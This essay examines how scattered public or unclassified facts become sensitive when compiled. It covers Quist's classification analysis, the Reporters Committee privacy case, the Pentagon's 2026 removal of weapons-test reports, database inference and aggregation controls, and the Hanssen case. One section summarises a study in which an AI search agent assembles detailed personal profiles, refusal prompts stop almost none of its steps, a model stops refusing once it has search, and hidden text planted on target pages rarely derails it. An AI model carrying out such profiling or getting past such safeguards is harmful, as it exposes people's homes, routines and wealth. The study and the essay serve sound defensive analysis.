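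Quist notes that one ground for the injunction was that the article might speed up weapons programmes in smaller countries, although the Soviet Union probably knew its contents already. The government was trying to delay those countries in getting the information, and it did so for about six months. Then a researcher found a report with comparable details on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and a newspaper printed a letter that covered much of the same ground. The government dropped the case in September, and the magazine ran the article in November.

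The Supreme Court gave scattered facts more protection in a privacy case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS journalist had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept such records on more than 24 million people, and most of the entries were already public in some courthouse or police station. The Court held that the FBI could still refuse, because it saw a great difference between what a diligent search of those places might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The justices said people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of such records, meaning that they are hard to find.

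Medico had no right to make the courthouse files secret, but he benefited from the work it took to visit every courthouse. The Court refused to let people avoid that work by requesting the FBI's computerized summary. The ruling binds agencies that hold a summary but doesn't stop an outsider from compiling one. That gap hardly mattered in 1989, when compiling one meant travelling to the courthouses.

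### The order against information silos

Inside the government, practical obscurity depended on agencies keeping their records about people apart. President Trump's executive order of 20 March 2025, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, targets that separation by directing agency heads to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, and to let agencies share and consolidate those records. It also calls for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even when a contractor holds the data. Agencies had thirty days to rescind or change guidance that impeded this access or sharing.

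The order applies only as far as the law permits. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to share a person's records with another agency without that person's consent, though it has many exceptions. Lawsuits soon followed, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, read Social Security records while a challenge continued.

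The tax agency's sharing of records with immigration enforcement shows more clearly what joining records can do. In the summer of 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked the Internal Revenue Service for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received roughly 47,000. An immigration file may show that somebody is liable to deportation, and a tax return shows where that person lives. Either record alone is of limited use to an arresting officer, so this is an association in the sense used earlier. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked further disclosures, finding that the earlier ones had probably broken the tax-privacy law. The agencies relied on an exception in the tax code rather than on the silos order, though the order may have encouraged the exchange.

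People who filed those returns relied on a rule that a court could enforce. No comparable rule covers people whose details are scattered across public websites, who were protected only by the effort it took to collect those details.

### How much effort is worth protecting

Classification officials have tried to quantify that cost. Governments classify some scientific data that a competent rival could measure for itself, so that the rival has to spend time and money measuring it. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission defended withholding information about certain nuclear constants and reactor fuels, saying that this slowed unfriendly nations "by making them perform the work themselves". The commission accepted that this secrecy would cause some loss to American science.

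Quist knew of only one occasion when anyone had specified how much work discovering a fact must take to justify keeping it secret. In August 1945, the leaders of the Manhattan Project set a rule for the Smyth Report, the official public account of the atomic bomb. They agreed to release a fact if fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Quist turned this into a threshold of 15 scientist-years and thought it still suitable more than 45 years later. He also thought it would be easy to estimate the effort an adversary would need, because an advanced country would need about as much as the United States had needed.

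*Classification of Compilations of Information* contains a draft rule under which a collection of unclassified facts would be classified if it took substantial effort to produce and an adversary would need about as much effort to reproduce it. The rule would have been an exception to Quist's general position that compilations should stay unclassified if the compiler adds nothing to the facts.

Quist rejected the exception, arguing that the rule for scientific data covers work that needs scientific skill, whereas a clerk can assemble a compilation. He found the same distinction in commercial law. Most appeals courts refused copyright to collections whose only merit was the labour of making them, and the Supreme Court upheld that position in a 1991 case about a telephone directory. Effort spent on rearranging public facts likewise does not count under trade secret law.

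These reasons are weaker than they look, because copyright and trade secret law decide who may profit from a piece of work, while classification delays adversaries. An adversary who needs fifteen clerks for a year is delayed as long as one who needs fifteen chemists for a year. Quist himself wrote that delay sometimes matters more than effort. He gave the example of uranium enrichment in Brazil and South Africa, where secrecy and other obstacles reportedly gave opponents of nuclear weapons time to gain power and end the programmes. By that standard, clerical work also deserves protection for as long as it remains slow to do.

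Quist relied instead on the expert-reader rule, under which anyone deciding whether to classify a fact must assume that its recipient is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related unclassified information. He supported the rule with a passage from *Marchetti* that agencies also cite to justify withholding a trivial-looking fact after someone requests it. Quist concluded from the passage that officials should identify the dangerous fact before they release anything. The rule ignores the effort of finding facts because it assumes the reader already knows all the related unclassified ones.

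### A million pages in an afternoon

Suppose an adversary wants to know which small firms repair a particular American radar. The clues are scattered through a million pages of published contracts, budget documents and trade magazines. An analyst who reads 40 pages an hour would need 25,000 hours to read them all. At 1,600 working hours a year, that is 15.6 person-years, just over the Manhattan Project's threshold.

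A language model could do the first reading instead. At about 700 tokens a page (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the million pages come to 700 million tokens. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of about 63 cents per million input tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so reading them would cost about $440. If 500 copies of the model each read 2,000 pages at 20 pages a minute, they finish in 100 minutes. If they pass one page in a thousand to a human analyst, the analyst reads those 1,000 pages in 25 hours, or about three working days.

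The human effort has fallen a thousandfold, from 15.6 person-years to less than 0.02. If the US government had made the same list and classified it under the substantial-effort rule, it would now be protecting three days' work. Under that rule, officials should release the list. This is reasonable as far as it goes, because keeping the list secret no longer delays anyone, but it does little for people who relied on the million pages being too many to read.

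The model will miss some relevant pages and misread others. These errors matter to an adversary who needs to identify every repair firm, but much less to one who needs only three to send a convincing fake invoice.

The laboratory version of the rule holds up better. A model can read about corrosion faster than a chemist can, but a test that leaves a fuel rod in a reactor for a year still takes a year. Quist may have been right to treat compilations differently from measurements because clerical work was the kind most likely to become easy, though he did not give that reason.

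The expert-reader rule imagines someone who has read everything related to a defence programme. In 1991 no such person existed, so the rule provided a margin of safety. An AI agent with a search tool now comes much closer to that imaginary reader, so an official who takes the rule seriously has to foresee what software could infer from the whole public record. Officials can't do that from memory, but before releasing a document they could run the same software on it and the record together. Older releases are harder to deal with. A document that an official cleared in 1995 against the public record of the time can now be combined with thirty years of later publications and satellite photographs, and nobody can recall it.

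### Experiments on assembling open facts

Researchers have tested this mostly with information about people, which is easier to study than information about weapons. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of several hundred Reddit users and asked them to guess traits such as age, income and place of residence. A complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", for instance, points to a driver in Melbourne. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. The models used only the text the researchers supplied and did not search for more.

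*Profiling for Pennies*, from May 2026, added the search for information. Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts with a person's name and main affiliation. The model writes search queries, scores each result for relevance, novelty and likely value from its short preview, and pays to read only the promising pages. It extracts facts and links from those pages, checks that they concern the right person, and adds, corrects or deletes entries in a running profile. At the end of each round, it looks for gaps in the profile and for conclusions that no single page contains, then starts another round.

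The targets were 30 first authors from a computer science conference, all of whom had consented. People checked every fact by hand. Human experts attempted the same task, as did ordinary chatbots with and without web search.

| Method | Facts found per person | Share correct | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 5 |
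| Agent using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 a person. It took slightly longer than the human experts but found more, about 89 correct facts to their 15. It also produced six or seven wrong ones, while the experts made no errors. The experts stopped after 18 minutes on average. They would presumably have found more in a day, but that would have cost a day's wages.

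Without web search, the chatbots produced three or four claims on average, almost none of them true. The models' weights therefore held too little of the information to be useful, and the danger came from searching for facts and combining them. The models also stopped refusing once they could search. Qwen3 Coder declined 97 per cent of requests without a search tool and none with one.

A second trial used 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent, running on GPT-4.1, found about 68 valid facts on each in six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92 per cent of its findings correct. In one case it started from a personal homepage that linked to a social media account. The account showed weekday posts from cafés around an office in one city, weekend posts from another city and regular visits to expensive restaurants. From these the agent worked out the person's weekly commute, the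 location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. No single post contained any of these facts, and the volunteer confirmed them all.

Most of what the agent collected was less sensitive than that. Much of it was career history and achievements, so a count of facts overstates the harm. Half the participants were scholars, who publish a great deal about themselves, so Chen and colleagues treat the study's figures as a likely upper bound for ordinary people. On the other hand, the models they used are now several generations old.

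The defences had almost no effect. Instructions telling the models to refuse privacy-invading tasks stopped between 0 and 7 per cent of the steps, probably because each step, such as scoring a snippet or pulling names out of a page, resembles ordinary office work. Hidden text planted on the target's own web pages to confuse the agent worked less than 1 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues were more hopeful about what publishers can do, such as stripping location data from photographs and not linking a person's accounts to one another. These measures restore a little of the effort that searching used to take.

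Chen and colleagues also surveyed 60 people. Respondents rated an assembled profile as more invasive than any of its parts but disagreed about whether looking up public information was an invasion. The Supreme Court faced the same tension in the case over Medico's rap sheet.

Research on the question is still thin. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences over a decade. Of these, 92 per cent dealt with training data or with cryptographic protection of users' chats, and less than 8 per cent dealt with inference, leaks through agents or the gathering of public facts. In their example, a commercial research tool asked about a particular person found the name of that person's cat in a comment buried in a web page. A pet's name is a common answer to a password-recovery question.

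None of these experiments involved a military secret. Facts about a person are convenient to collect because a name links the pages, while the documents that reveal a weapon's weaknesses may share no such label. The experiments make it plausible that AI could assemble a weapon's profile from open sources, but they don't measure how well it would do so.

### The weapons-testing reports

The Pentagon has already acted on that possibility. Its office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons work before mass production begins and reports to Congress every year. On 30 July 2026, the office took down the links to 25 years of these annual reports, all of them unclassified. *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that the director, Amy Henninger, restricted them to holders of a Common Access Card,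 the military's identity card.

The department explained the move almost entirely in terms of aggregation, using a version of the mosaic theory in which AI does the analyst's work. *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, published in Responsible Statecraft, quotes the department's warning that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine separate unclassified data points into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences and infrastructure.

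Two statutes seem to conflict with limiting access to the reports to people with a military identity card, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. One requires a version of each annual report that is "unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". The other requires the department to post on a public website any report that the law obliges it to send to Congress. POGO could not see how a wish for better operational security would override these requirements.

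Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the armed services committees, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 August, urging the Pentagon to restore the reports at once (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In their twenty-sixth question, they asked what analysis had led to the removal. Most of the other questions concerned the testing office, whose authorised civilian staff Hegseth had cut from 126 to 30 the year before. In a Military Times interview that Defense News also carried, Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, called it "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in defence spending.

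Critics have some reason for suspicion, given the history. Under the Biden administration, the department tried to mark the reports as controlled unclassified information, which would also have hidden them, without using AI as a justification. It gave up after a public outcry. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional and Government Accountability Office analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that recent reports had already lost most of their useful detail. If so, the newest volumes would add little to an enemy's profile, but the removal also covered older ones, which he praised as highly informative.

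The removal was also incomplete as a security measure, because the office had removed the index pages but left many of the documents in place. On 17 August POGO could still open reports on the Pentagon's site by typing their old addresses, and it published a full set of links. A Pentagon official did not deny to Responsible Statecraft that the addresses worked. Any foreign intelligence service interested in American weapons would have downloaded the volumes years ago anyway.

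The time needed to read the annual reports doesn't explain much either. If they average 400 pages, the 25 volumes come to 10,000 pages. At 40 pages an hour, one analyst could read them all in 250 hours, or about six weeks, without any AI, which was never a serious obstacle to a government. The removal does make the reports harder to find for a reporter or congressional aide who doesn't know the old addresses. The effect is probably stronger for the office's lists of the programmes it oversees, which appear at such irregular intervals that even POGO couldn't be sure it had found them all.

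The department's best argument is that AI could join the reports to millions of other pages, such as maintenance contracts and accident investigations. The radar example shows how easy that has become. But the compilation test would have required an original classification authority to name a harmful link that the collection reveals and no single volume does. One such link might be a weakness that recurs through several generations of the same missile, since each volume covers only one year. The department has not named such a link or mentioned the test in its published explanations, and the reports remain unclassified. It seems to have restricted access based on a general claim about what AI can do, without making a compilation finding.

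The department could have checked that claim by giving a strong model the public record without the 25 reports, asking for a vulnerability profile of, say, one fighter aircraft, and then repeating the exercise with the reports included. The difference between the two profiles would roughly measure h(K, A) − h(K), the quantity that Pozen thought courts were accepting without checking. A small difference would not prove the reports harmless, because a foreign service may hold other material and a later model may do better. The test would still provide more evidence than the department has offered, and officials could show the results privately to a judge or a congressional committee.

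Warren and Norcross asked for answers by 26 August. The Pentagon official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft that month would not say whether future reports would appear only on the restricted site. The office usually publishes its annual report early in the year, so the next one is due within a few months.

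## Why rules for single records fail to protect collections

Closing off 25 volumes of test reports was a crude remedy, but computer security has never found a precise one that works for every collection. Secure systems mostly control access one record at a time, by comparing the record's label with the user's clearance. By the 1980s, researchers had noticed that a user could pass every check and still end up with information they weren't cleared to have.

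Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues reviewed attempts to solve this problem in a 1996 report for the National Computer Security Center, the part of the National Security Agency that evaluated secure computers. They concluded that database software could not solve it alone, because the problem arises from what the data mean and not from a fault in the software.

### Aggregation and inference, defined

Let L(r) be the label on a record r. A user may read r if the user's clearance is at least L(r), so someone whose clearance matches the highest label in a set S may read all of S. Aggregation occurs when the set as a whole needs a higher label than any record in it:

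L(S) > max L(r), taken over every record r in S.

If every record in a collection is unclassified but the whole collection is Secret, a user with no clearance passes the check on each record and ends up with the Secret collection. Combined data can also be less sensitive than the individual records. The average of a thousand confidential salaries may be harmless, which is why census offices can publish statistics drawn from private returns.

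Inference occurs when a user works out a protected fact by combining permitted records with what they already know. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, divided the facts in a database into those a given user may see and those the user may not. An inference problem exists when the user's knowledge, including the answers to earlier queries, contains any fact the user may not see. Because people start with different knowledge, two users with the same clearance can read the same records, yet only one of them might learn the protected fact.

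Denning and a co-author, Morgenstern, also proposed a way to measure inference. If H(y) is a reader's uncertainty about a secret y, and H(y|x) is the uncertainty that remains once the reader has seen x, then x removes this share of it:

(H(y) − H(y|x)) / H(y)

The result is 0 if x reveals nothing about the secret and 1 if x reveals all of it. *Inference and Cover Stories*, a National Security Agency paper released in 2011 without its author's name, includes a mock classification guide that lists four confidential specialities a unit might have. Uncleared staff see Russian language and metalinguistics only as "language", and optical fibre transmission and civil engineering only as "engineering". An outsider who knows that a unit has one of the four, and thinks them equally likely, has two bits of uncertainty. The word "language" leaves two possibilities, or one bit, so the vague description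 reveals half of the secret.

Denning and Morgenstern saw serious drawbacks in the measure. H(y|x) is usually impossible to calculate, and the formula ignores the effort of putting facts together. For example, a reader can in principle recover almost any encrypted message by trying every key, so the measure treats the message as fully revealed even if the search would never finish.

### The secret agency's phone book

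Researchers usually illustrate aggregation with the phone book of a secret government agency. Anyone can call and get one person's number, but the whole book is classified.

Ashby and colleagues asked what the agency was trying to protect. It might be the total number of staff, the size of each division, or the names of people with unusual skills. A reader could infer any of these from the book, so the label on the collection is a rule against an inference that nobody has written down. Until somebody specifies that inference, nobody can say how many entries are too many, as with the missile silos.

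A list of army units poses the same problem. Each unit is unclassified, but the full list is classified, presumably to hide how well the army could fight. The combat units would reveal that directly, but a reader might also estimate it from the communications units alone. Limiting the number of units in a list would not prevent this, because a short list can reveal more than a long one, depending on which units it includes.

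In these cases, which the 1996 report calls cardinal aggregation, the records are all of one kind and the danger grows with their number. Some researchers thought such rules fundamentally unsound, much as Quist did. Agencies adopt them anyway, because treating every phone number or unit as a secret would halt daily work.

Aggregation by connection (the report's "data association") can arise from only two records. Lunt (1990), in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, gave the example of the number 17.3, which is not classified by itself but may become classified when it appears under the heading "yield" beside the name of a weapon.

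A defence against one kind of aggregation does little against the other. A cap of 49 records per person would not stop someone from reading the purchase ledger and the staff list that together identify the submarine's valve. Keeping different kinds of record apart would not protect the phone book, because its entries are all of one kind.

### Raising labels when the database is designed

A designer who knows that a connection is secret can often protect it without hiding the facts on either side. In an example from Ashby and colleagues, fairly junior staff at the fictional Acme Technology Company may know the firm's projects and its clients but not which client is paying for which project. The designer puts the projects in one table and the clients in another, then lists the pairs in a third table with a higher label, so staff who can't read that table can't match projects to clients.

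A rule that hides a connection in one record fails if readers can infer the same connection from other records. *Inference and Cover Stories* describes a unit called XYZ that specialises in Russian. The unclassified version of its record gives the speciality as "language", but includes the unit's real phone number to keep the record believable and usable. An uncleared reader can use an unclassified phone book to find who works at that number, then check an unclassified table of education records to see what they studied. The remedy is to invent a false phone number as well, or to raise the classification of one of the other tables.

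SRI International, a research institute, built a tool called DISSECT to find such routes automatically. It searched for tables connected by more than one route, where one route had a lower label than another. A person still had to judge whether both routes meant the same thing. The tool could work only because a database has a schema, a fixed description of its tables and what each column contains.

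Raising labels has other limits. Some facts are already public, and the law requires others to be. Raising the label on one item can create a new way to infer another. Every increase also denies the information to someone who was using it.

T. Y. Lin, a computer scientist, worked out how to raise as few labels as possible. If the dangerous sets are {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}, an official need only raise the labels on A and F, since every set contains at least one of them. C and F would also work. Lin's method turns Quist's jigsaw principle of classifying a key piece into a procedure, but someone must first supply the list of dangerous sets.

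Nobody can produce that list by checking every combination. Even a store of 10,000 documents has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. An official who judged one combination a second for 1,600 hours a year would need almost nine years to finish the pairs and about 29,000 years to finish the triples. Adding one document would create 10,000 new pairs and about 50 million new triples.

The work is less than these totals suggest, because nearly all the combinations are harmless and an official could dismiss many at once, such as every pair that includes a canteen menu. But deciding which groups to dismiss takes the same foresight as writing the list, and the official would also have to be right about documents that nobody has written yet.

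### Counting what each person has seen

Another approach leaves the labels alone and limits how much of a collection any one person can read. In the simplest version, an administrator divides the collection into blocks. For example, if more than 300 of 1,000 records would be sensitive together, the administrator can split them into ten blocks of 100 and give each user access to three. Users then can't read a record in a fourth block, even if they need it.

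Marks, Motro and Jajodia, in *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, replaced the blocks with a running count for each user. An official first names a protected group, such as everyone in a certain room, and sets a threshold T. The software tracks D, the number of records from that group the user has already received. When a new query arrives, it calculates M, the number of new records from the group the answer would reveal, and answers only if D + M is at most T. It doesn't count the same record twice for the same user.

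An earlier version of this system had a loophole, which its designers demonstrated on a ten-person phone book. The protected group was the people in room 307 of building 1. The software counted only queries that mentioned both building and room, so a user could avoid the count by asking about each separately. Five people worked in building 1, and three worked in a room numbered 307 in some building. Only Jones and Helmick were on both lists, so they were the protected group. A user could also identify them by asking for everyone in building 1 and then removing those in rooms 305 and 455.

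Marks and colleagues closed both loopholes by counting toward the threshold any query that returned names and might include someone in the protected group. They then proved that a single user could not get past the threshold by queries alone. The proof covers a database with one table whose contents do not change, and queries with conditions such as "building equals 1" but not "salary below $50,000". It does not hold if the agency has to publish the names of everyone in building 1, because a user can subtract from the published list.

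Users who work together can defeat a limit on how many records each account may open. Suppose a store describes 500 sites and each account may open 49. Ten accounts can collect 490 sites, and an eleventh can collect the last ten. Lowering the limit to ten would force an adversary to use 50 accounts, but it would also stop an honest planner from comparing eleven sites. One limit of 49 shared by all users would prevent collusion, but nobody could open another site after the 49th.

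If the limit resets every month, one user can do the same as eleven accomplices by collecting all 500 sites over eleven months. Keeping the history permanently would prevent this, but it would eventually lock out long-serving staff who had done nothing wrong.

### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms have a related problem, since an analyst who has seen one company's private plans should not advise its rival. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) expressed the rule that British firms had to follow as a mathematical model. It groups each company's files into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. A user may open a file if it belongs to a company whose files they have already opened, or to a conflict class from which they have opened nothing.

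A new analyst can open any file. After reading a file on Oil Company A, the analyst can no longer open files on Oil Company B but can still open those on Bank A. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the files on Oil Company A would be closed instead. Ordinary labels can't express this rule because the permission depends on what the analyst has already read, not on the file.

The rule works only if there are enough people. A class with five car makers needs at least five analysts, or at least one company's files will be closed to everyone. Even five may be too few, because if all of them choose Oil Company A as their oil client, none of them can open the files on Oil Company B.

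Information can also leak through what people write. An analyst who has read Oil Company A's files might copy information from them into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B could read it. Brewer and Nash therefore barred users from writing to one company's files if they could read another company's undisguised data. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, pointed out that this rule was so severe that a user could write to only one object, and only early in the system's life.

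Ashby and colleagues did not count the wall as a defence against aggregation, because the files of two rival oil companies are no more sensitive together than apart. The wall could still protect a dangerous pair, such as a purchase ledger and a staff list. If an administrator put both in the same conflict class, anyone who opened one would lose access to the other. But someone would first have to recognise that the pair was dangerous, and two colleagues could still each open one and share what they read. The model also gives each dataset only one conflict class. If a staff list were dangerous beside both a ledger and a travel log, all three would have to share a class, and nobody could open both the ledger and the travel log, even if those two were harmless together.

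Brewer and Nash defined a user as a human being. If each program had its own access history, a person could open files on two competing companies by using two programs. By the same reasoning, ten AI agents working for one analyst should share a single access history.

### What a refusal gives away

Systems that track a user's history eventually have to refuse a query, and the refusal can reveal the secret. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three private numbers, and the software refuses any query whose answer would let the user work out one of them. The user asks for their sum and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the software refuses. Knowing the largest would give away a number only if all three were 5, so the user now knows all three.

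If the largest number were more than 5, the software could have reported it, because the user would not know which of the three it was. The largest can't be less than 5, because the three numbers add up to 15. It must therefore be exactly 5, so the software's refusal, which was meant to protect the numbers, reveals that all three are 5.

In 2005, Nissim, Krishnaram Kenthapadi and Nina Mishra proposed a remedy. The software would decide whether to refuse by looking only at the new question and at earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has. The user could then predict every refusal and would learn nothing from it. In the example, the software would refuse to give the largest number after giving the sum, whatever the numbers were. This rule also makes the software refuse many questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

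A missing record can reveal information, just as a refusal can. Lunt described a rule that made salaries above $75,000 secret and left lower ones open. If everyone gets a ten per cent rise, an employee on $70,000 disappears from the open table. A colleague who remembers the old salary and knows about the rise can calculate that the new one is $77,000. Answering only from permitted records does not always prevent disclosure either. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* covers cases where protected data depend on data the user is allowed to see. For example, if everyone in a grade earns the same, hiding one person's salary does not protect it when the user can see the salary of a colleague in that grade.

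### Differential privacy

Some systems release only totals and averages, and refuse to give them for very small groups. A user can get round this with a tracker, a series of permitted questions whose answers together reveal the answer to a forbidden one. For example, if the 20 people in an office earn $1,000,000 in total, and everyone except the director earns $920,000 in total, the director earns $80,000.

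Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. A method satisfies it if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the data's owner chooses. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so nobody can tell much from an answer about whether the director's record was in the data. NIST, the American standards institute, describes differential privacy as a way to quantify the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset.

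The losses add up. If one answer can change the odds by a factor of at most e^0.1, and a second answer with fresh noise can do the same, both together can change them by at most e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2. In general, answers with losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Ten answers with a loss of 0.1 each have a combined loss of at most 1, which is a factor of about 2.7. For a hundred such answers the limit is 10, a factor of about 22,000, so the guarantee gives almost no protection.

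This rule, known as composition, handles collusion better than counting records does. If eleven accounts each receive one answer at 0.1 and pool their answers, the total loss is at most 1.1, a factor of about 3. The owner can set a total budget in advance and stop answering when users have used it up, so they cannot exceed it by pooling their answers.

Differential privacy protects each person's contribution to a statistic, but the secrets in a government store are often of another kind. An analyst who asks which firm makes a particular valve needs an answer that depends on a single record. If a method with ε = 0.1 would name the right firm 1 per cent of the time without that record, it could name it at most about 1.1 per cent of the time with it, so its answers would be useless to the analyst.

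Secrets that depend on many records have the opposite problem. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near, Darais and colleagues expect a privacy-preserving analysis to reveal useful information about the population. Suppose the secret agency has 5,000 staff and publishes a noisy count of them with ε = 0.1. The usual method would give a figure within 30 of the truth about 95 per cent of the time. This would hide each employee's presence well, but a foreign service would learn the agency's approximate size, and hiding that size may have been the reason for classifying the phone book.

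### When a model reads free text

In 1996 Ashby and colleagues listed artificial intelligence among the fields related to their own, because its researchers wanted machines to infer new facts from known ones. Database designers were trying to prevent such inferences. A language model that answers questions from a store of documents combines both aims in one system. Checking the user's permission for each passage is still a rule for single records.

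Documents have no schema. In a database, 17.3 sits in a column called "yield" on a row for one weapon, and a designer can move that column to a separate table. In a store of reports, the number may be in one paragraph, the word "yield" in the paragraph before, and the weapon's name in a different file under a nickname. A tool like DISSECT has no columns to trace there. A reader has to understand the text to make the connection, and modern models are good at that.

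The system also supplies background knowledge. Many researchers simplified the inference problem by assuming that users knew only what was in the database, though Ashby and colleagues warned that real adversaries would also use expertise and common sense. In 1996 that outside knowledge varied from user to user. A clerk might see the grade of steel in a valve without knowing that it limited how deep a submarine could dive. A model trained on engineering texts may be able to explain this to the clerk, so in Denning's terms K now includes much of the model's knowledge for every user.

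Donald Marks had found a partial way around the problem of outside knowledge. If a database contains both the open records and the secret, software can check whether they always occur together, without following the reasoning that connects them. If they don't, no valid deduction can lead from one to the other. But an agency that has kept the submarine's diving depth out of its unclassified database can't run this check there, because the database has nothing to compare with the documents about valves.

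Every defence that targets a particular secret requires someone to identify that secret first. Lin's method requires a list of dangerous sets, the counters of Marks and colleagues require protected groups and thresholds, and Brewer and Nash's wall requires conflict classes. The 1996 report left identifying sensitive collections entirely to the owner of the data. That was reasonable for a personnel database with six columns, but it is much less reasonable for a million emails, maintenance logs and meeting notes, whose owner may not know what they contain.

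Counting the sites a user has seen is also difficult. A counter must treat "the northern facility" and "Building 12" as the same place, and include all thirty sites that a travel report mentions in passing. It also needs a rule for what counts as seen. If an agent reads 600 passages and writes a three-sentence answer, counting the passages overstates what the user learned, while counting only the sentences may miss a conclusion that depends on all 600. An agent that reads records on 20 new sites in each search would exceed a limit of 49 on its third search, before doing anything unusual.

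One classical defence that does carry over easily is to give the whole store the label of the most sensitive combination it might contain, and admit only people cleared to that level. The agency needs only a cautious guess about the worst case, not a schema or a list of secrets. Ashby and colleagues thought this defence usually impractical, because it restricts harmless records along with dangerous ones and shuts out people who need the records.

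A classification label on the whole store also doesn't enforce need-to-know. Most of the research in the 1996 report dealt with people who lacked a clearance, and set aside cleared people who had no reason to see a particular file. Lunt recorded one participant's warning that need-to-know rules, such as one that lets managers see only their own subordinates' salaries, often don't fit levels and compartments. Once a thousand people hold the clearance for a consolidated store, the label lets any of them ask the model to combine whatever is in it.

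## What insiders took from shared stores

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government joined many of its data stores because investigators concluded that separation had kept officials from using what they already knew. An insider, meaning a person with authorised access who uses it to cause harm, could then steal from one desk information that had been spread across many offices. The known cases partly support this, though some of the worst spies did not need a joined store.

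### The case for joining them

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report called resistance to sharing information the biggest obstacle to good intelligence analysis. In one of its examples, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, held information in January 2000 that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, who became one of the hijackers. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none did.

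The commissioners blamed the need-to-know rule itself, which works only if officials can tell in advance who will need a record. An analyst can't request a file without knowing that it exists, and the file's owner may not know what the analyst is working on. Defenders gain from combining records, as spies do. If one agency has a suspect's name and another has a photograph of an unnamed man meeting bomb-makers, the two records together might justify an arrest.

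Officials also had personal reasons to hold back, since they risked prosecution or discipline for sharing too much but no penalty for sharing too little. That caution could do enormous harm. Nearly 3,000 people died in the attacks, and no leak described below is known to have caused deaths on that scale.

The commission recommended that agencies keep their own databases and make them searchable by other agencies, rather than combine them into one. The author of a report would separate the information from its source so that the shareable part could go to as many people as possible. Readers could request more, and the network would grant or refuse each request and record who had made it. The design came largely from a task force of the Markle Foundation, a charity that works on technology and security.

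Congress and the agencies did much of this over the following years. At a March 2011 hearing, published as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), senators credited sharing with stopping Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway. They also listed cases where sharing had failed. A warning about Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, reached an American embassy in Africa but did not reach the counterterrorism centre in time. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a terrorism task force knew he was writing to a terrorism suspect but did not tell the Army.

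These examples don't all support the same remedy. One of the committee's successes began when a chemical supplier reported a student's suspicious purchases to the FBI, which took a phone call and didn't require a shared store. The White House's review of the Christmas Day plot concluded that analysts already had most of the relevant information but had failed to put it together. That finding supports building tools that search across records more than it supports giving more people access to those records.

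### The FBI's case files

Robert Hanssen, an FBI supervisor, sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then to Russia, on and off, from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. The attorney general asked William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, to find out how. Webster's seven-member commission found in *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) that Hanssen relied almost entirely on one computer system in his last period of spying, which began in 1999.

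The FBI's Automated Case Support system held files on all the bureau's investigations, criminal and counterintelligence, up to the Secret level. Most of the staff could use it. An agent could restrict a file to the people working on the case or to the office that had opened it, but many agents didn't know how. One specialist estimated that half the agents she supported had never heard of the restrictions until she told them.

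By then, Hanssen was the FBI's liaison to a State Department office and carried documents between the two agencies. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the FBI had moved him out of a more senior job partly because he couldn't handle classified information properly. He kept full access to the case files, although his liaison work probably required very few of them.

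Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the Soviet Union, used only his ordinary permissions. The system's logs showed thousands of files he had downloaded or displayed for long enough to copy, and about 500 of these should have had tighter restrictions. "Any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system," he told the Webster commission's staff. The CIA had the same problem some years earlier, when its officer Aldrich Ames, also a Soviet spy, logged on to a computer and was surprised to find he could read about double agents.

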